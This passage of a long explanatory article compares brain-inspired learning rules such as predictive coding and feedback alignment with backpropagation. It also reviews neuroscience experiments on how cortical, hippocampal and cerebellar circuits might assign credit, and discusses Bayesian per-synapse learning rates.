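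All of these tests are tiny beside current AI training. ResNet-50 has about 25 million weights, and GPT-3 had 175 billion. A typical ResNet-50 run makes 90 passes through 1.28 million photographs, and the forward pass takes about 4 billion multiplications per photograph. A full update takes three times as many, and each multiplication comes with an addition, so the total is about 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. GPT-3 took roughly 100,000 times as much, and leading models have since used far more than GPT-3. The raw lifetime anchor, 10²⁴ FLOP, is about 300,000 times the ResNet-50 total. Any claim that these rules would perform well or badly at the scale of a brain is therefore a long extrapolation.

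### Four explanations of the lag

One explanation is that errors compound with depth. Suppose each layer turns the returning error signal by only 10° in a random direction. The cos²θ rule then guarantees 74% of normal progress after ten layers, but 5% after 100. A learning rule could therefore match backpropagation in a ten-layer test and fail in GPT-3, which has 96 layers.

The best evidence for this explanation is the experiment by Akrout and colleagues, who removed nearly the whole gap in accuracy by changing only the feedback. Slow hardware or neglect by researchers cannot account for that result. But if signals in the cortex pass through far fewer stages than GPT-3 has layers, compounding would harm a brain much less than a large language model.

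A learning rule may also need a network designed around it. Engineers chose today's layer types, starting weights and learning rates because they work with backpropagation. Innocenti and colleagues trained very deep predictive coding networks after rescaling the layers, which suggests that some earlier failures came from the network's design. Adjusting the settings alone has helped less, as Kunin and colleagues found with the weight mirror. But such tuning keeps the architecture fixed, so a network built for the rule might still do better.

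Hardware could matter too. The computer scientist Sara Hooker coined the phrase *hardware lottery* for how an idea's success depends on the machines available to test it. Al Mubasher and Awad explain that backpropagation has done well in this lottery partly because its main operation is multiplying large matrices, which AI chips do best. Training in batches also keeps all parts of the chip synchronized and spreads fixed overhead over many examples, and fast memory makes it practical to store activities for the backward pass. Rules that update one synapse at a time, whenever a spike arrives, leave much of such a chip idle.

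But most of the comparisons in the table give accuracy after training, and a rule that ran ten times slower would still get the same score. Slow hardware therefore can't directly explain random feedback's 76-point deficit, though it can explain why nobody has tried these rules on a large language model and why researchers could do fewer trial runs.

Chips built for spiking neurons support the same conclusion. They have been available for small experiments since 2018, but have not by themselves produced a rule that learns hard tasks. Intel's experimental Loihi chip did over 1,000 times better than conventional solvers on a problem called sparse coding, using a measure that combines energy and time. Yet, as Al Mubasher and Awad point out, engineers still train large spiking networks on ordinary graphics chips, with a form of backpropagation, and then move them to the special chip.

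The remaining explanation for the gap is that researchers have put less effort into the alternatives. *Is Bio-Inspired Learning Better than Backprop?* (Gupta, Modi and colleagues, 2022) lists aids that researchers have spent years developing for backpropagation, including optimisers, methods for choosing settings, and techniques such as batch normalisation, which keeps a layer's activities in a steady range. Brain-inspired rules have few equivalents. If lack of effort explains the gap, it should shrink as people work on these rules, and it has. In 2018, the best alternative in the scaling test reached about a quarter of backpropagation's accuracy on ImageNet, whereas several rules now come within a point of backpropagation.

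Most of that progress, though, came from making updates more like backpropagation's. The weight mirror learns the forward weights, and Ernoult and colleagues trained their targets to imitate backpropagation's errors. Work on strictly local rules has also helped. Forward-forward went from handwritten digits to ImageNet in three years, but it remains far behind. This pattern suggests that closeness to the gradient matters a great deal in networks of this kind. It may also reflect how researchers chose what to pursue, because many of them measured success by closeness to backpropagation.

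### Does the gap widen when tuning is equal?

An experiment could separate these explanations by training networks of several depths and widths and tuning every learning rule equally carefully for each network. If errors compound, the gap should widen with depth but not with width. If poor settings are the cause, careful tuning should close the gap at every depth. Hardware should affect training time but not accuracy.

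Song, Millidge and colleagues (2024), in *Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation*, ran a small experiment of this type with predictive coding. They trained networks of 1 to 15 layers on FashionMNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, and tried 13 learning rates for each rule at each depth. The gap widened with depth in favour of predictive coding, the opposite of what Pinchetti and colleagues found in convolutional networks.

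The two results are less contradictory than they look. Song and colleagues used only 60 training pictures per category and hidden layers of 64 neurons. They measured the average error over all of training, which rewards a fast start more than a good final result. Pinchetti and colleagues instead reported the best accuracy, on harder tasks with much more data. Depth clearly does not make every alternative fail, but both experiments were far smaller than the scale that matters for forecasts.

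### Settling first, learning second

Song and colleagues think predictive coding learns faster because they let the activities move freely while the network settles. Researchers who wanted exact gradients had treated this movement as a defect and tried to limit it. In the process Song and colleagues call *prospective configuration*, the network first finds the activity it should have had, and then changes its weights to make that activity more likely next time.

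In one example, a bear sees a river and expects to hear water and smell salmon. One day it smells the salmon but hears nothing, perhaps because of an injured ear. In a minimal network, the sight drives one hidden neuron, which drives two outputs, sound and smell. All the weights start at 1, so both outputs are 1, but sound should be 0 and smell should be 1.

Backpropagation lowers the weight into the hidden neuron and the weight from it to the sound output. With a learning rate of 0.2, both fall to 0.8. The sound output drops to 0.64, as it should. But the smell output depends on the same hidden neuron, so it also drops, to 0.8, and the bear partly forgets the smell of the salmon.

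In predictive coding, the hidden neuron first settles at 2/3, a compromise between its input and the two outputs. At that level, the smell output would be too low, so an error of 1/3 appears there. The network then strengthens the weight to the smell output and weakens the other two. With a learning rate of 0.51, the sound output falls to the same 0.64, but the smell output falls only to 0.92.

Song and colleagues measure this kind of interference with *target alignment*, the cosine of the angle between the change in the outputs and the change that would lead straight to the right answer. In the example, it is 0.87 for backpropagation and 0.98 for predictive coding. It is always 1 in a network with no hidden layers. In randomly generated linear networks with up to 25 layers, target alignment fell with depth under backpropagation and stayed much higher under predictive coding.

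This is consistent with the gradient being the steepest direction in weight space. Backpropagation follows that direction but computes each weight's change as if the others would stay fixed, so when several layers change together, the outputs can stray from the direct path to the target. Target alignment, however, describes only one example at a time. A step that moves the output straight toward the target for one picture may still worsen the output for another, and Song and colleagues expect brains to have separate mechanisms for protecting old memories.

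### Learning under conditions closer to a brain's

In the standard tests, a network trains on shuffled examples, averages its updates over a large batch, and goes through the whole set dozens or hundreds of times. An animal has its experiences one at a time and in order, and many never recur. Backpropagation depends on the averaging because the update for a single example can be erratic.

Batches can also give brain-inspired rules unrealistic help. The method in *Biologically Plausible Learning via Bidirectional Spike-Based Distillation* trains two spiking networks, one from picture to label and one from label to picture, so that their activities match in every layer. The paper claims performance comparable to backpropagation's on images, text characters and time series. But each layer's update compares every example with the others in the batch, so a brain using this rule would have to hold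 those other examples in memory.

Song and colleagues therefore changed the conditions one at a time. Most of these tests used FashionMNIST and a four-layer network with 32 neurons in each hidden layer, and each rule got its own best learning rate. Predictive coding did better in all of them:

- **Online learning.** The network updated its weights after every picture. Predictive coding learned faster with such small batches and reached a lower final error.
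- **Continual learning.** Training switched between two sets of five categories after every four updates. Predictive coding forgot less of the set it had left and relearned it faster.
- **Changing environments.** Every 64 passes through the data, the experimenters reshuffled the labels of five of the ten categories. This gave predictive coding a particularly large advantage.
- **Small data.** Predictive coding reached a lower error when there were few pictures per category.

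It also earned more reward on three simple control problems, such as balancing a pole on a cart.

These gains are per update. Settling usually stopped after about 60 steps, which by the earlier count takes 122 multiplications per weight, or 40 times as many as a backpropagation update. Predictive coding would therefore have to learn 40 times as much from each update to match backpropagation per operation. The extra computation could still be worthwhile for an animal that must learn from a single encounter with a predator.

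Another test, on CIFAR-10 with a convolutional network, came close to matching the number of operations the two methods used. The predictive coding network changed its weights at each of 16 settling steps, so Song and colleagues also gave backpropagation 16 updates on every batch. Predictive coding did better here too. But making 16 updates on the same images is a poor way to use backpropagation, which would normally make each update on a different batch.

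The advantage may also depend on network size. Song and colleagues chose small networks because the best large ones exceed 95% accuracy on FashionMNIST whichever rule trains them, which leaves no difference to measure. If spare capacity makes the choice of rule matter less, the advantage might shrink in a brain, with its 10¹⁴ synapses. It might not shrink on harder tasks, but nobody has tested this.

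### When weaker rules win

Gupta and colleagues compared backpropagation with feedback alignment, DFA, Hebbian learning, predictive coding and a version of difference target propagation. They trained four-layer networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the task of classifying film reviews as positive or negative. The brain-inspired rules did best with only 20% of the training data and 20 passes through it. In that setting, all five beat backpropagation on CIFAR-10, Hebbian learning by 20 points. With all the data and 100 passes, backpropagation roughly matched the best of them on CIFAR-10, but difference target propagation stayed ahead on CIFAR-100.

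Hebbian learning also reached its final accuracy in about five passes, while backpropagation took around 100. A Hebbian update needs about two multiplications per weight, compared with three for backpropagation. At face value, Hebbian learning therefore used one-thirtieth as many operations, which would be a large advantage in learning per operation.

The settings make this hard to accept. On the image tasks, backpropagation used the Adam optimiser with a learning rate that started at 0.00001 and was scheduled to fall during training. The usual default is 0.001. Gupta and colleagues say they searched for the best rate, but one this low would make learning slow under almost any rule. The Hebbian network also had advantages the others lacked, including a step that removes correlations between pixels and a different kind of classifier on top.

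The film-review results are better evidence, because backpropagation used a learning rate of 0.001 there and still fell 12 points behind with 20% of the data and 100 passes. Overfitting probably explains much of this. On CIFAR-100, backpropagation was about 60 points more accurate on the training pictures than on new ones, while the gap for most of the other rules was between 6 and 22 points. A rule that cannot fit its training data closely has less chance to memorise it. To compare all the rules on plain networks, Gupta and colleagues left out dropout, a standard remedy for overfitting that randomly silences neurons during training. An engineer with little data would use dropout.

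### What a fair test would hold fixed

A fair test of learning per operation would give each rule the same total number of operations, including those spent on settling and on training the feedback connections. Matching the number of passes is not enough, because one pass can take 40 times as much work under one rule as under another. Each rule should also get the same number of tuning runs and the same number of weights, arranged in whatever architecture suits it best.

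The test would then have to vary depth and width separately, over a wide enough range to reveal a trend. It would also need two versions of the data, one in which the learner could revisit shuffled examples as often as its budget allowed, as in ordinary machine learning, and one in which examples would arrive once, in a natural order, and the learner would have to perform well throughout. No comparison described so far meets all these conditions. A rule could easily lose on the first version and win on the second, and then the value of *k* would depend on which kind of learning a forecast is about.

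## What do experiments show about credit assignment in the brain?

In the most direct experiment so far, neurons with opposite roles in a task received opposite signals in their dendrites, the branches that collect a neuron's inputs. This suggests that the cortex can send different teaching signals to different neurons. Gradient-like learning needs such signals, and a single reward signal broadcast to all neurons cannot provide them. But no experiment has traced an error back through several stages of a brain or measured the alignment angle between a brain's synaptic changes and the gradient.

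### Errors as differences in activity

In 2020, Lillicrap, Santoro and colleagues drew several earlier proposals together in *Backpropagation and the brain*. They suggested that feedback connections could shift the activity of lower neurons toward values that would have given a better output, without needing to carry separate error signals. Each synapse would then learn from the difference between its neuron's activity with and without this feedback. Target propagation and equilibrium propagation both fit this description.

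In the small network from the first section, backpropagation's error signals were 1 for A and −0.5 for B. Suppose feedback shifts each neuron's activity by a tenth of its error signal, in the opposite direction. A falls from 1 to 0.9, and B rises from 0.5 to 0.55. Multiplying the change in A by the inputs to its two synapses, 1 and 2, gives −0.1 and −0.2. These are the gradient's entries for those weights, divided by ten and with their signs flipped. The same cells carried both the activity and the error, and no neuron had to fire at a negative rate. But the feedback still had to push each neuron by the right amount, so the weight transport problem remains.

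A synapse also needs a way to compare activity at two moments. *Theories of Error Back-Propagation in the Brain* describes contrastive learning, which makes this comparison much as equilibrium propagation does. When the two neurons a synapse connects are active together, the synapse weakens during the prediction and strengthens once the right answer has arrived. This requires a signal to mark which period is under way. Whittington and Bogacz say it is unclear whether the brain has such a signal, though rhythms such as the hippocampal theta oscillation might supply it. Synapses that instead followed the rate of change of activity would need only one rule, but they would still need a signal to prevent learning while the prediction is forming.

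### Errors in dendrites and in bursts

A brain could also separate activity signals from error signals in space. Pyramidal neurons, the main excitatory cells of the cortex, have *basal* dendrites around the cell body and a long *apical* dendrite that ends in a tuft near the cortical surface. Forward signals arrive mostly near the cell body, while much of the feedback arrives in the tuft.

In 2018, Sacramento and colleagues based a model circuit on this arrangement. Inhibitory neurons in each layer learn to predict the feedback from the layer above and cancel it in the apical dendrite. When a teaching signal changes the activity of the layer above, the feedback no longer matches the prediction, and the uncancelled part is the error.

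In the small network, the output of 1.5 reaches A through a feedback weight of 2 and adds 3 units of excitation, which the inhibitory neurons have learned to subtract. If a teaching signal pushes the output down to 1.4, the excitation falls to 2.8 while the inhibition stays near 3, leaving −0.2 in A's apical dendrite. B has a feedback weight of −1, so its remainder is +0.1. The remainders are proportional to backpropagation's error signals but have the opposite signs, because they give the direction in which each cell's activity should change. They pull each cell's firing slightly away from the level its basal inputs alone would produce, and the basal synapses change to close that gap. The circuit needs no separate learning phase, but the remainders are correct only if the feedback weights match the forward ones.

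Payeur and colleagues (2021) proposed that neurons signal errors through *bursts*, groups of spikes in quick succession. Count each lone spike or burst as one event. In their model, forward input sets how many events a neuron produces, and feedback to the apical dendrite sets how many of them are bursts. In simplified form, a synapse changes by

$$\Delta w = \eta\, x\,(b - \bar p\, e)$$

where *x* is its recent input, *e* the rate of events, *b* the rate of bursts and $\bar p$ the neuron's usual proportion of bursts. If a neuron produces ten events a second and 20% are usually bursts, it should produce two bursts a second. Feedback that raises this to three strengthens the active synapses, and feedback that lowers it to one weakens them. The neuron produces ten events a second in every case, so the error need not disturb the forward message. Some synapses respond mainly to the first spike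 of a burst and others mainly to the later ones, so a single axon could carry both messages.

*Towards deep learning with segregated dendrites* (Guerguiev, Lillicrap and Richards, 2017) presents an earlier dendritic model that compares activity in two phases. It notes that one class of inhibitory neurons is especially sensitive to bursts, and speculates that these neurons could help compute the difference in activity without separate phases.

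The anatomy partly supports these models. *Cortico-cortical feedback engages active dendrites in visual cortex* reports that a substantial share of feedback connections end on apical dendrites, too far from the cell body to affect it much by passive spread. That would keep errors separate from activity. But apical dendrites can also generate their own electrical signals, which can reach the cell body, so feedback may help determine what a neuron represents as well as what it learns.

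### O'Reilly's account of the cortex

*This is how the Neocortex Learns* (O'Reilly, 2026) claims that only one existing theory explains cortical learning from the algorithm down to the chemistry. According to this theory, the cortex constantly predicts what will happen next, and the error is the difference between its activity during the prediction and its activity when the outcome arrives.

The circuit runs through the pulvinar, a part of the thalamus deep in the brain. Each pulvinar neuron receives many ordinary connections from higher cortical areas, which together produce a prediction. It also receives one or a few very strong connections from a lower area. The cells behind these strong connections fire in bursts every 100 to 200 milliseconds and are otherwise silent. Each burst replaces the predicted pattern of activity with one representing what actually happened. The pulvinar sends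 both patterns back to the cortex, one after the other, and connections within the cortex spread the difference to other areas.

This theory suggests that a brain could get its correct outputs from what happens in the next moment. It also doesn't need dedicated error neurons, which predictive coding requires and for which O'Reilly finds little evidence. The timing is less settled. *Deep Predictive Learning in Neocortex and Pulvinar* (2020), which presents an earlier version of the theory, had an outcome arriving about every 100 milliseconds, whereas O'Reilly now estimates that a full cycle of prediction and outcome takes roughly 200 milliseconds.

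A synapse could detect the difference by keeping a fast and a slow average of the same signal and subtracting the slow one. Suppose the fast average has a time constant of 20 milliseconds and the slow one 100, and both have settled at a firing rate of 25 spikes a second. If the rate then jumps to 50 for 100 milliseconds, the fast average reaches 49.8 and the slow one 40.8, a difference of +9. A drop from 50 to 25 gives −9, and a steady rate gives zero. O'Reilly proposes that two enzymes compete in this way, with CaMKII strengthening the synapse and DAPK1 weakening it. Both respond to the same calcium-driven signal, so the proposal works only if CaMKII responds faster.

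The main new evidence is a 2026 experiment by Jang and colleagues, which O'Reilly describes. They stimulated pairs of connected pyramidal neurons outside the living animal for 200 milliseconds at a time, with a firing rate that either stayed the same or changed halfway through. After ten repetitions, the synapses had changed as follows.

| First 100 ms | Second 100 ms | Change in the synapse |
|---|---|---|
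| 25 Hz | 50 Hz | stronger |
| 50 Hz | 25 Hz | weaker |
| 25 Hz | 25 Hz | no net change |
| 50 Hz | 50 Hz | no net change |

A plain Hebbian rule predicts the most strengthening in the last row, where the two neurons were most active together. The first two rows contain the same total activity, so their different results must come from the order of that activity. This is good evidence that some synapses respond to rising and falling activity.

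The experiment gives less support to O'Reilly's particular circuit, because the rule that Scellier and Bengio proposed for equilibrium propagation makes the same prediction without involving the pulvinar. Both neurons in each pair also changed their firing rates together, so the experiment cannot show whether the change in the synapse depends on a change in the receiving neuron's activity alone or in the product of the two neurons' activities. And the experimenters imposed the rates, so the result does not show whether feedback in a living brain produces the right rises and falls.

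O'Reilly argues that the brain must approximate backpropagation, largely because nothing else trains large artificial networks as well. After so much research, he argues, the discovery of something better looks increasingly unlikely. That is reasonable, but it cannot settle whether brains have a better rule, because it assumes that researchers would already have found one. The successful large networks were also trained with exact backpropagation, not O'Reilly's approximation. His own spiking networks have learned a range of cognitive tasks, but this is much weaker evidence that his approximation scales.

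### Opposite signals for neurons with opposite roles

An experimenter has to know which way each neuron should change to recognise a teaching signal, and nobody knows this for a natural task such as playing the piano. In *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task* (2025), Francioni, Tang and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing the neurons' roles themselves. *Nature* published the study in February 2026, according to MIT, where the team worked, but the figures below are from the 2025 preprint.

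Six mice learned to rotate a striped pattern on a screen using the activity of eight or ten pyramidal neurons in the retrosplenial cortex, an area near the back of the brain. The researchers randomly divided the neurons into two groups. Activity in the P+ group turned the pattern toward a target angle, and activity in the P− group turned it away. A mouse that reached the target within 28 seconds got sugar water. The researchers set the difficulty so that chance activity would succeed about half the time. The mice's average success rate was 63% over the first eight days and 80% over the next six, which they achieved mainly by reducing activity in the P− group.

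The researchers used a microscope to record calcium signals, a sign of neural activity, near each cell body and farther up its apical dendrite. For each event that appeared in both places, they calculated how much larger or smaller the dendritic signal was than expected from the cell-body signal. In all six mice, the dendritic signal was relatively large in P+ neurons while the error was falling and in P− neurons while it was rising. A broadcast signal would have affected both groups in the same way.

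Francioni and colleagues controlled for the possibility that the dendrites only reflected the cell's own firing, which could happen because P+ activity reduces the error by design. Their measure removes whatever the cell-body signal predicts, and the pattern remained when they considered only neurons whose cell bodies were equally active in both conditions.

The signal was small, with the two groups differing by about 0.15 standard deviations whether the error was falling or rising. A classifier using the dendritic signals of all the recorded neurons correctly predicted whether a trial was about to succeed 57% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. Calcium imaging is noisy, so the true signal may be stronger. Even a weak signal could guide learning if each synaptic change were small, as with the noisy rules in the second section.

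We also don't know how closely the signal resembles a gradient. The pattern's angle depended on the average activity of the P+ neurons minus that of the P− neurons. With five neurons in each group, the true gradient therefore has only two values, one fifth for every P+ neuron and minus one fifth for every P− neuron. The experiment could show that the signals had the right signs, but not that the brain can give each neuron an error of the right size.

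Another result suggests that the signal may follow correlation as well as cause. Neurons that had no connection to the screen, but whose activity resembled that of P+ or P− neurons, received the same kind of signal as the neurons they resembled. An exact gradient would be zero for a neuron with no influence on the outcome, but these neurons may have had some influence by exciting or inhibiting the ones that controlled the pattern.

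To test whether learning needs the signal, Francioni and colleagues used light to activate inhibitory cells that suppress apical dendrites. The difference between the groups disappeared, and the mice did not learn. They succeeded on only 56% of trials in the last six days. This supports a causal role for the dendrites. But the light also cut the rate of events near the cell bodies to about a fifth of normal. The researchers recalibrated the task for this lower activity, but it may still be part of the reason the mice did not learn.

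The signals tracked whether the error was rising or falling rather than its size, so they differed from those in textbook backpropagation. Francioni and colleagues say their results could also fit difference target propagation, because the dendrites seemed to carry a target for the cell body. They leave open whether the signals guide changes in synapses or only affect activity from moment to moment.

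The experiment makes it less likely that the cortex learns from broadcast reward alone. Such a learner could make almost no progress in the worst case, as calculated in the second section. But the chosen neurons controlled the screen with no further layers in between. Researchers still don't know whether errors travel from one cortical stage to another or each stage computes its own.

### Different rules within one neuron

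If apical and basal dendrites have different jobs in learning, their synapses might also change by different rules. *Distinct synaptic plasticity rules operate across dendritic compartments in vivo during learning* (Wright, Hedrick and Komiyama, 2025) tested this by tracking individual synapses in the motor cortex of mice as they learned a movement. Basal synapses tended to strengthen if they were active when the neuron fired, as a Hebbian rule predicts. Apical synapses tended to strengthen if they were active together with nearby synapses on the same branch. Blocking the neuron's firing made basal synapses strengthen less but did not affect apical synapses.

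This rules out a single Hebbian rule for the whole neuron. It also fits the broad idea that the two kinds of dendrite do different work. In UC San Diego's *Groundbreaking Study Uncovers How Our Brain Learns*, Komiyama says the finding fundamentally changes how researchers understand credit assignment in the brain. That claim goes further than the data. The experiment measured which synapses changed, not whether they received any signal about their effect on the movement, so it isn't evidence for either a neuron-specific teaching signal or a broadcast one. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Synapses in individual neurons do not follow a single strategy during learning* (2025), neuroscientist Daniel Tornero praised the work but called it descriptive.

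The apical rule also fits awkwardly with models in which apical input exists to deliver errors. If those synapses strengthen through activity on their own branch, they may be learning patterns of their own. In an earlier experiment that points the same way, *Dendritic Compartmentalization of Learning-Related Plasticity* (Godenzini, Shai and Palmer, 2022), mice learned to fear a sound. The mice's auditory neurons then responded to it more strongly in the tuft, which the models reserve for error signals, but not in the basal dendrites. The stronger tuft response made the neurons fire more.

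### The hippocampus, the cerebellum and dopamine

Neuroscientists have known for longer about neuron-specific teaching signals outside the many-layered cortex. One occurs in CA1, the output area of the hippocampus, a structure essential for memory. A CA1 neuron sometimes produces a *plateau potential*, a long-lasting rise in voltage in its distant dendrites. According to *Synaptic plasticity through a naturalistic lens*, a single plateau can strengthen inputs that were active seconds before or after it, even if they didn't coincide with the neuron's firing. If a plateau occurs as a mouse passes a certain spot, the neuron can start to respond when the mouse is near that spot.

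Each plateau is specific to one neuron. Unlike a gradient, it mainly marks what the cell should learn, without measuring how wrong the cell was. But O'Reilly cites evidence of an inhibitory feedback loop that prevents overtraining, so the teaching signal may shrink as the neuron learns, much as an error would. Plateaus in CA1 depend on input from the entorhinal cortex, which O'Reilly treats as a training signal for the synapses from another hippocampal area, CA3. This learning happens in a single layer that receives the teaching signal directly, so no error has to pass through other modifiable connections. Experiments have found a similar mechanism in some output neurons of the cortex, but the source of its teaching signal is unclear.

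Such a rule would be data-efficient, since one experience can be enough. But O'Reilly notes that the changes in CA1 are mostly temporary, and regards them as a quick way to read out knowledge that slower learning has built up.

The cerebellum, which helps to fine-tune movement, has the clearest arrangement for delivering errors. Each Purkinje cell, the output neuron of the cerebellum's outer layer, receives many weak inputs, called parallel fibres, and one strong input, called a climbing fibre. In the standard account, the climbing fibre fires when a movement goes wrong, and the parallel-fibre synapses active at the time weaken. *Climbing Fibers Provide Graded Error Signals in Cerebellar Learning* argues that these signals vary in strength rather than being all or nothing. Different Purkinje cells can therefore receive different errors, of different sizes. As in CA1, though, the error goes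 straight to the layer that learns, so this system avoids the hardest part of credit assignment in a deep network.

The error signal may not indicate which way a given cell should change. Bouvier and colleagues proposed that climbing fibres also fire spontaneously, slightly disturbing the movement. Under their rule, synapses weaken only if an error signal follows such a disturbance. The cell would then learn by trial and error, much like node perturbation in the second section. According to the review, the rule contradicts the prevailing view of these synapses, and existing data on eye movements do not support it.

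Dopamine is closer to a pure broadcast, because neurons release it, and the related chemical noradrenaline, across large groups of cells without regard to what each cell contributed. Mark Harnett, who led the brain-computer interface study, told MIT that this kind of learning works but is inefficient, because all the neurons and synapses get essentially the same signal. Dopamine can still produce selective changes when it acts on eligibility traces, since only recently active synapses have them, and it may also work together with more specific signals. Francioni and colleagues cite studies that implicate dopamine in learning brain-computer interface tasks, but they do not know whether it contributes to the signals they found in dendrites.

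### Do networks trained by backpropagation look more like brains?

Researchers also compare trained networks with brain recordings, reasoning that a network that learns like the brain should also respond like it. A common method is *representational similarity analysis*. The researcher shows the same images to a network and to a person in a brain scanner, then measures, within each, how much the responses to each pair of images differ. The score is high if the pairs that produce similar responses in the network also do so in the brain. A score of 1 is a perfect match, and 0 means no relationship.

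Leutenegger (2026), in *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution*, used this method to compare learning rules. He trained the same small convolutional network with backpropagation, feedback alignment, predictive coding and a rule based on spike timing, and left one version untrained. He then compared their responses to 720 images with brain scans of three people. In V1, the first visual area of the cortex, the untrained network scored 0.053 and the backpropagation network 0.022. Since a network with no training outscored one trained with backpropagation, these scores are not a reliable guide to how the brain learns.

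The result did not hold up. In a later paper, *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1 depends on a normalisation convention* (2026), Leutenegger traced it to a step in the analysis. The brain's responses to all the images shared a pattern. Unless the researcher subtracts this pattern, a comparison between two images mostly reflects the overall strength of the responses, which in V1 depends on the images' contrast. Subtracting the shared pattern for each scanning session cut the untrained network's lead from 0.030 to 0.005.

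The trained network came out ahead under a different method, which predicted the response of each small region of the scan from the network's activity. The same was true for all eight people in a second dataset. But a simple description of each image's brightness and contrast predicted V1 better than any of the networks. Across 28 versions of the original analysis, the untrained network was clearly ahead in five, the trained one in nine, and neither in 14.

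Even a stable ranking would be weak evidence about the learning rule. In the first study, the network trained with backpropagation classified 75% of test images correctly and the one trained with feedback alignment only 39%, yet their similarity scores did not differ significantly in an area of the cortex that responds to objects. Earlier work on recurrent networks also found that approximate rules and backpropagation through time matched neural data about equally well. Similarity tests measure what a network has learned, and different rules can reach much the same solution, so evidence about the rule itself has to come from observing neurons during learning.

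### Does gradient language fit any improvement?

A sceptic could object that calling the brain's learning an approximate gradient explains nothing, because the phrase fits any learning that works. The objection has a sound mathematical basis. If a small weight change $\Delta$ reduces the error, then $g\cdot\Delta$ is usually negative, where $g$ is the gradient of the error, so the change is less than 90° from the direction of steepest descent, whatever mechanism produced it.

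The same change can even count as the *steepest* possible one. Which direction is steepest depends on how one measures distance between sets of weights, and one can always choose a measure that favours Δ. Take the matrix

$$M = \frac{\Delta\Delta^T}{-\,g\cdot\Delta} + \left(I - \frac{gg^T}{|g|^2}\right)$$

where *I* is the identity matrix. Multiplying −*M* by *g* gives exactly Δ, because the second part of *M* removes anything along *g*. And whenever $g\cdot\Delta$ is negative, *M* is positive definite, which is all that a valid measure of distance requires. So for any update that improves performance to first order, someone can describe it afterwards as gradient descent.

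Calling an update an "approximate gradient" is informative only if we know its angle from the gradient. Updates 20° and 88° away both fit the description, but by the cos²θ rule the first guarantees about 700 times as much progress as the second. That factor matters far more than the label for forecasts based on the brain's computation. The average direction of change isn't enough to identify the mechanism, because random nudges with a broadcast reward also follow the gradient on average. A researcher who averaged synaptic changes over many trials could therefore mistake a very slow rule for a very fast one.

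Experimenters can make stricter predictions with the brain-computer interface because they decide how each neuron moves the pattern. If three neurons moved it with strengths of 3, 1 and 0, signals that followed the gradient should have the same proportions, while signals that marked only a neuron's group or its correlations would not. If the experimenters then switched a neuron from helping to hindering, its signal should reverse.

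To test whether credit assignment extends beyond the neurons that control the screen, researchers could record from neurons one stage earlier in the brain and stimulate each one to measure its effect on the controlling neurons. If the brain uses backpropagation, each earlier neuron's teaching signal should match that effect. Francioni and colleagues expect that experiments built on their method could distinguish between candidate algorithms, but they have not yet run a test of this kind.

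## Could synapses learn better than stochastic gradient descent?

Synapses could learn better than plain SGD, even with imperfect error signals, if each one adjusted its own step size well. In one simulated network, a rule that did this had about a tenth of the error of a rule with a single fixed learning rate. But standard optimisers already adjust the step size for each weight. The largest comparison so far suggests that a more brain-like adjustment would raise learning per operation by perhaps a quarter. The evidence that real synapses make any such adjustment is indirect.

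### Direction and step size

A rule can beat SGD by finding a better direction, as prospective configuration sometimes does in small networks, or by choosing better step sizes. To separate the two, write the change in weight *i* as

$$\Delta w_i = -\eta_i\,\hat g_i$$

where $\hat g_i$ is the rule's estimate of the gradient's entry for that weight and $\eta_i$ is the weight's own learning rate. SGD has good estimates but uses the same $\eta$ everywhere.

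The second section gave an example with two weights and an error of ½(100*a*² + *b*²), starting at *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 1. With a learning rate of 0.01, following the exact gradient took 195 steps to bring the error below 0.01, because a rate that is safe for *a* is far too small for *b*. Suppose a rougher rule makes *a*'s signal 50% too small and *b*'s 50% too large, but uses a rate of 0.01 for *a* and 1 for *b*. Each step then halves both weights' distance from zero, though *b* overshoots to the other side each time, and the error falls below 0.01 in four steps.

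The rates in this example come from the curvatures, which are not available to a synapse. The synapse would have to estimate a good rate from the signals that reach it.

### A synapse with error bars

Aitchison, Jegminat and colleagues (2021), in *Synaptic plasticity as Bayesian inference*, proposed that a synapse stores both an estimate of the right weight and how uncertain that estimate is. Their simplest case is a neuron that adds up its weighted inputs. Input $x_i$ is 1 if it has just fired and 0 otherwise. Some set of target weights would give the best output, and the neuron receives a feedback signal *f*, equal to that target output minus the actual output, plus noise.

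Let a synapse's estimate have mean μ and variance σ², and let *w*\* be its target weight. If the neuron uses μ as the weight, then

$$f = (w^* - \mu)\,x + \text{everything else}.$$

"Everything else" covers the errors of all the other synapses and the noise in the feedback. Call its variance $\sigma_\delta^2$. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating an estimate on new evidence, then gives

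$$\frac{1}{\sigma_{\text{new}}^2} = \frac{1}{\sigma^2} + \frac{x^2}{\sigma_\delta^2}, \qquad \mu_{\text{new}} = \mu + \frac{\sigma_{\text{new}}^2}{\sigma_\delta^2}\,x f .$$

The product *xf* is the ordinary gradient step for this neuron, apart from the noise. The factor in front of it is the learning rate, which is proportional to the synapse's variance. Each time the input fires, the variance shrinks a little, and so does the learning rate.

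Suppose two synapses both start with a variance of 1, in a neuron where $\sigma_\delta^2$ is 100. The first synapse's input has fired 900 times, so the synapse's variance is now 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1. The second synapse's input has fired only 25 times, so its variance is 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8. Both inputs now fire together, and the output is too low by 10. The first synapse strengthens by about 0.01 and the second by about 0.08. A fixed learning rate would change both by the same amount, although the error is more likely to come from the synapse that has been used less.

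With this rule alone, learning would eventually stop. Aitchison and colleagues therefore assume that the target weights drift, because the world changes and because the rest of the brain keeps learning. Drift adds two terms:

$$\Delta\mu \approx \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma_\delta^2}\,x f - \frac{\mu-\mu_{\text{prior}}}{\tau}, \qquad \Delta\sigma^2 \approx -\frac{\sigma^4}{\sigma_\delta^2}\,x^2 + \frac{2}{\tau}\left(\sigma_{\text{prior}}^2-\sigma^2\right).$$

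Here τ is the time over which the targets drift. Between spikes, the mean slides back toward a typical weight, $\mu_{\text{prior}}$, and the variance grows back toward its starting value, $\sigma^2_{\text{prior}}$. The variance is steady when spikes reduce it as fast as drift increases it. If it is well below its starting value, drift adds to it at a nearly constant rate, so $\nu\sigma^4$ must also be constant, where ν is the input's firing rate. This means that

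$$\sigma^2 \propto \frac{1}{\sqrt{\nu}},$$

and an input that fires a hundred times as often should have a tenth of the variance and a tenth of the learning rate.

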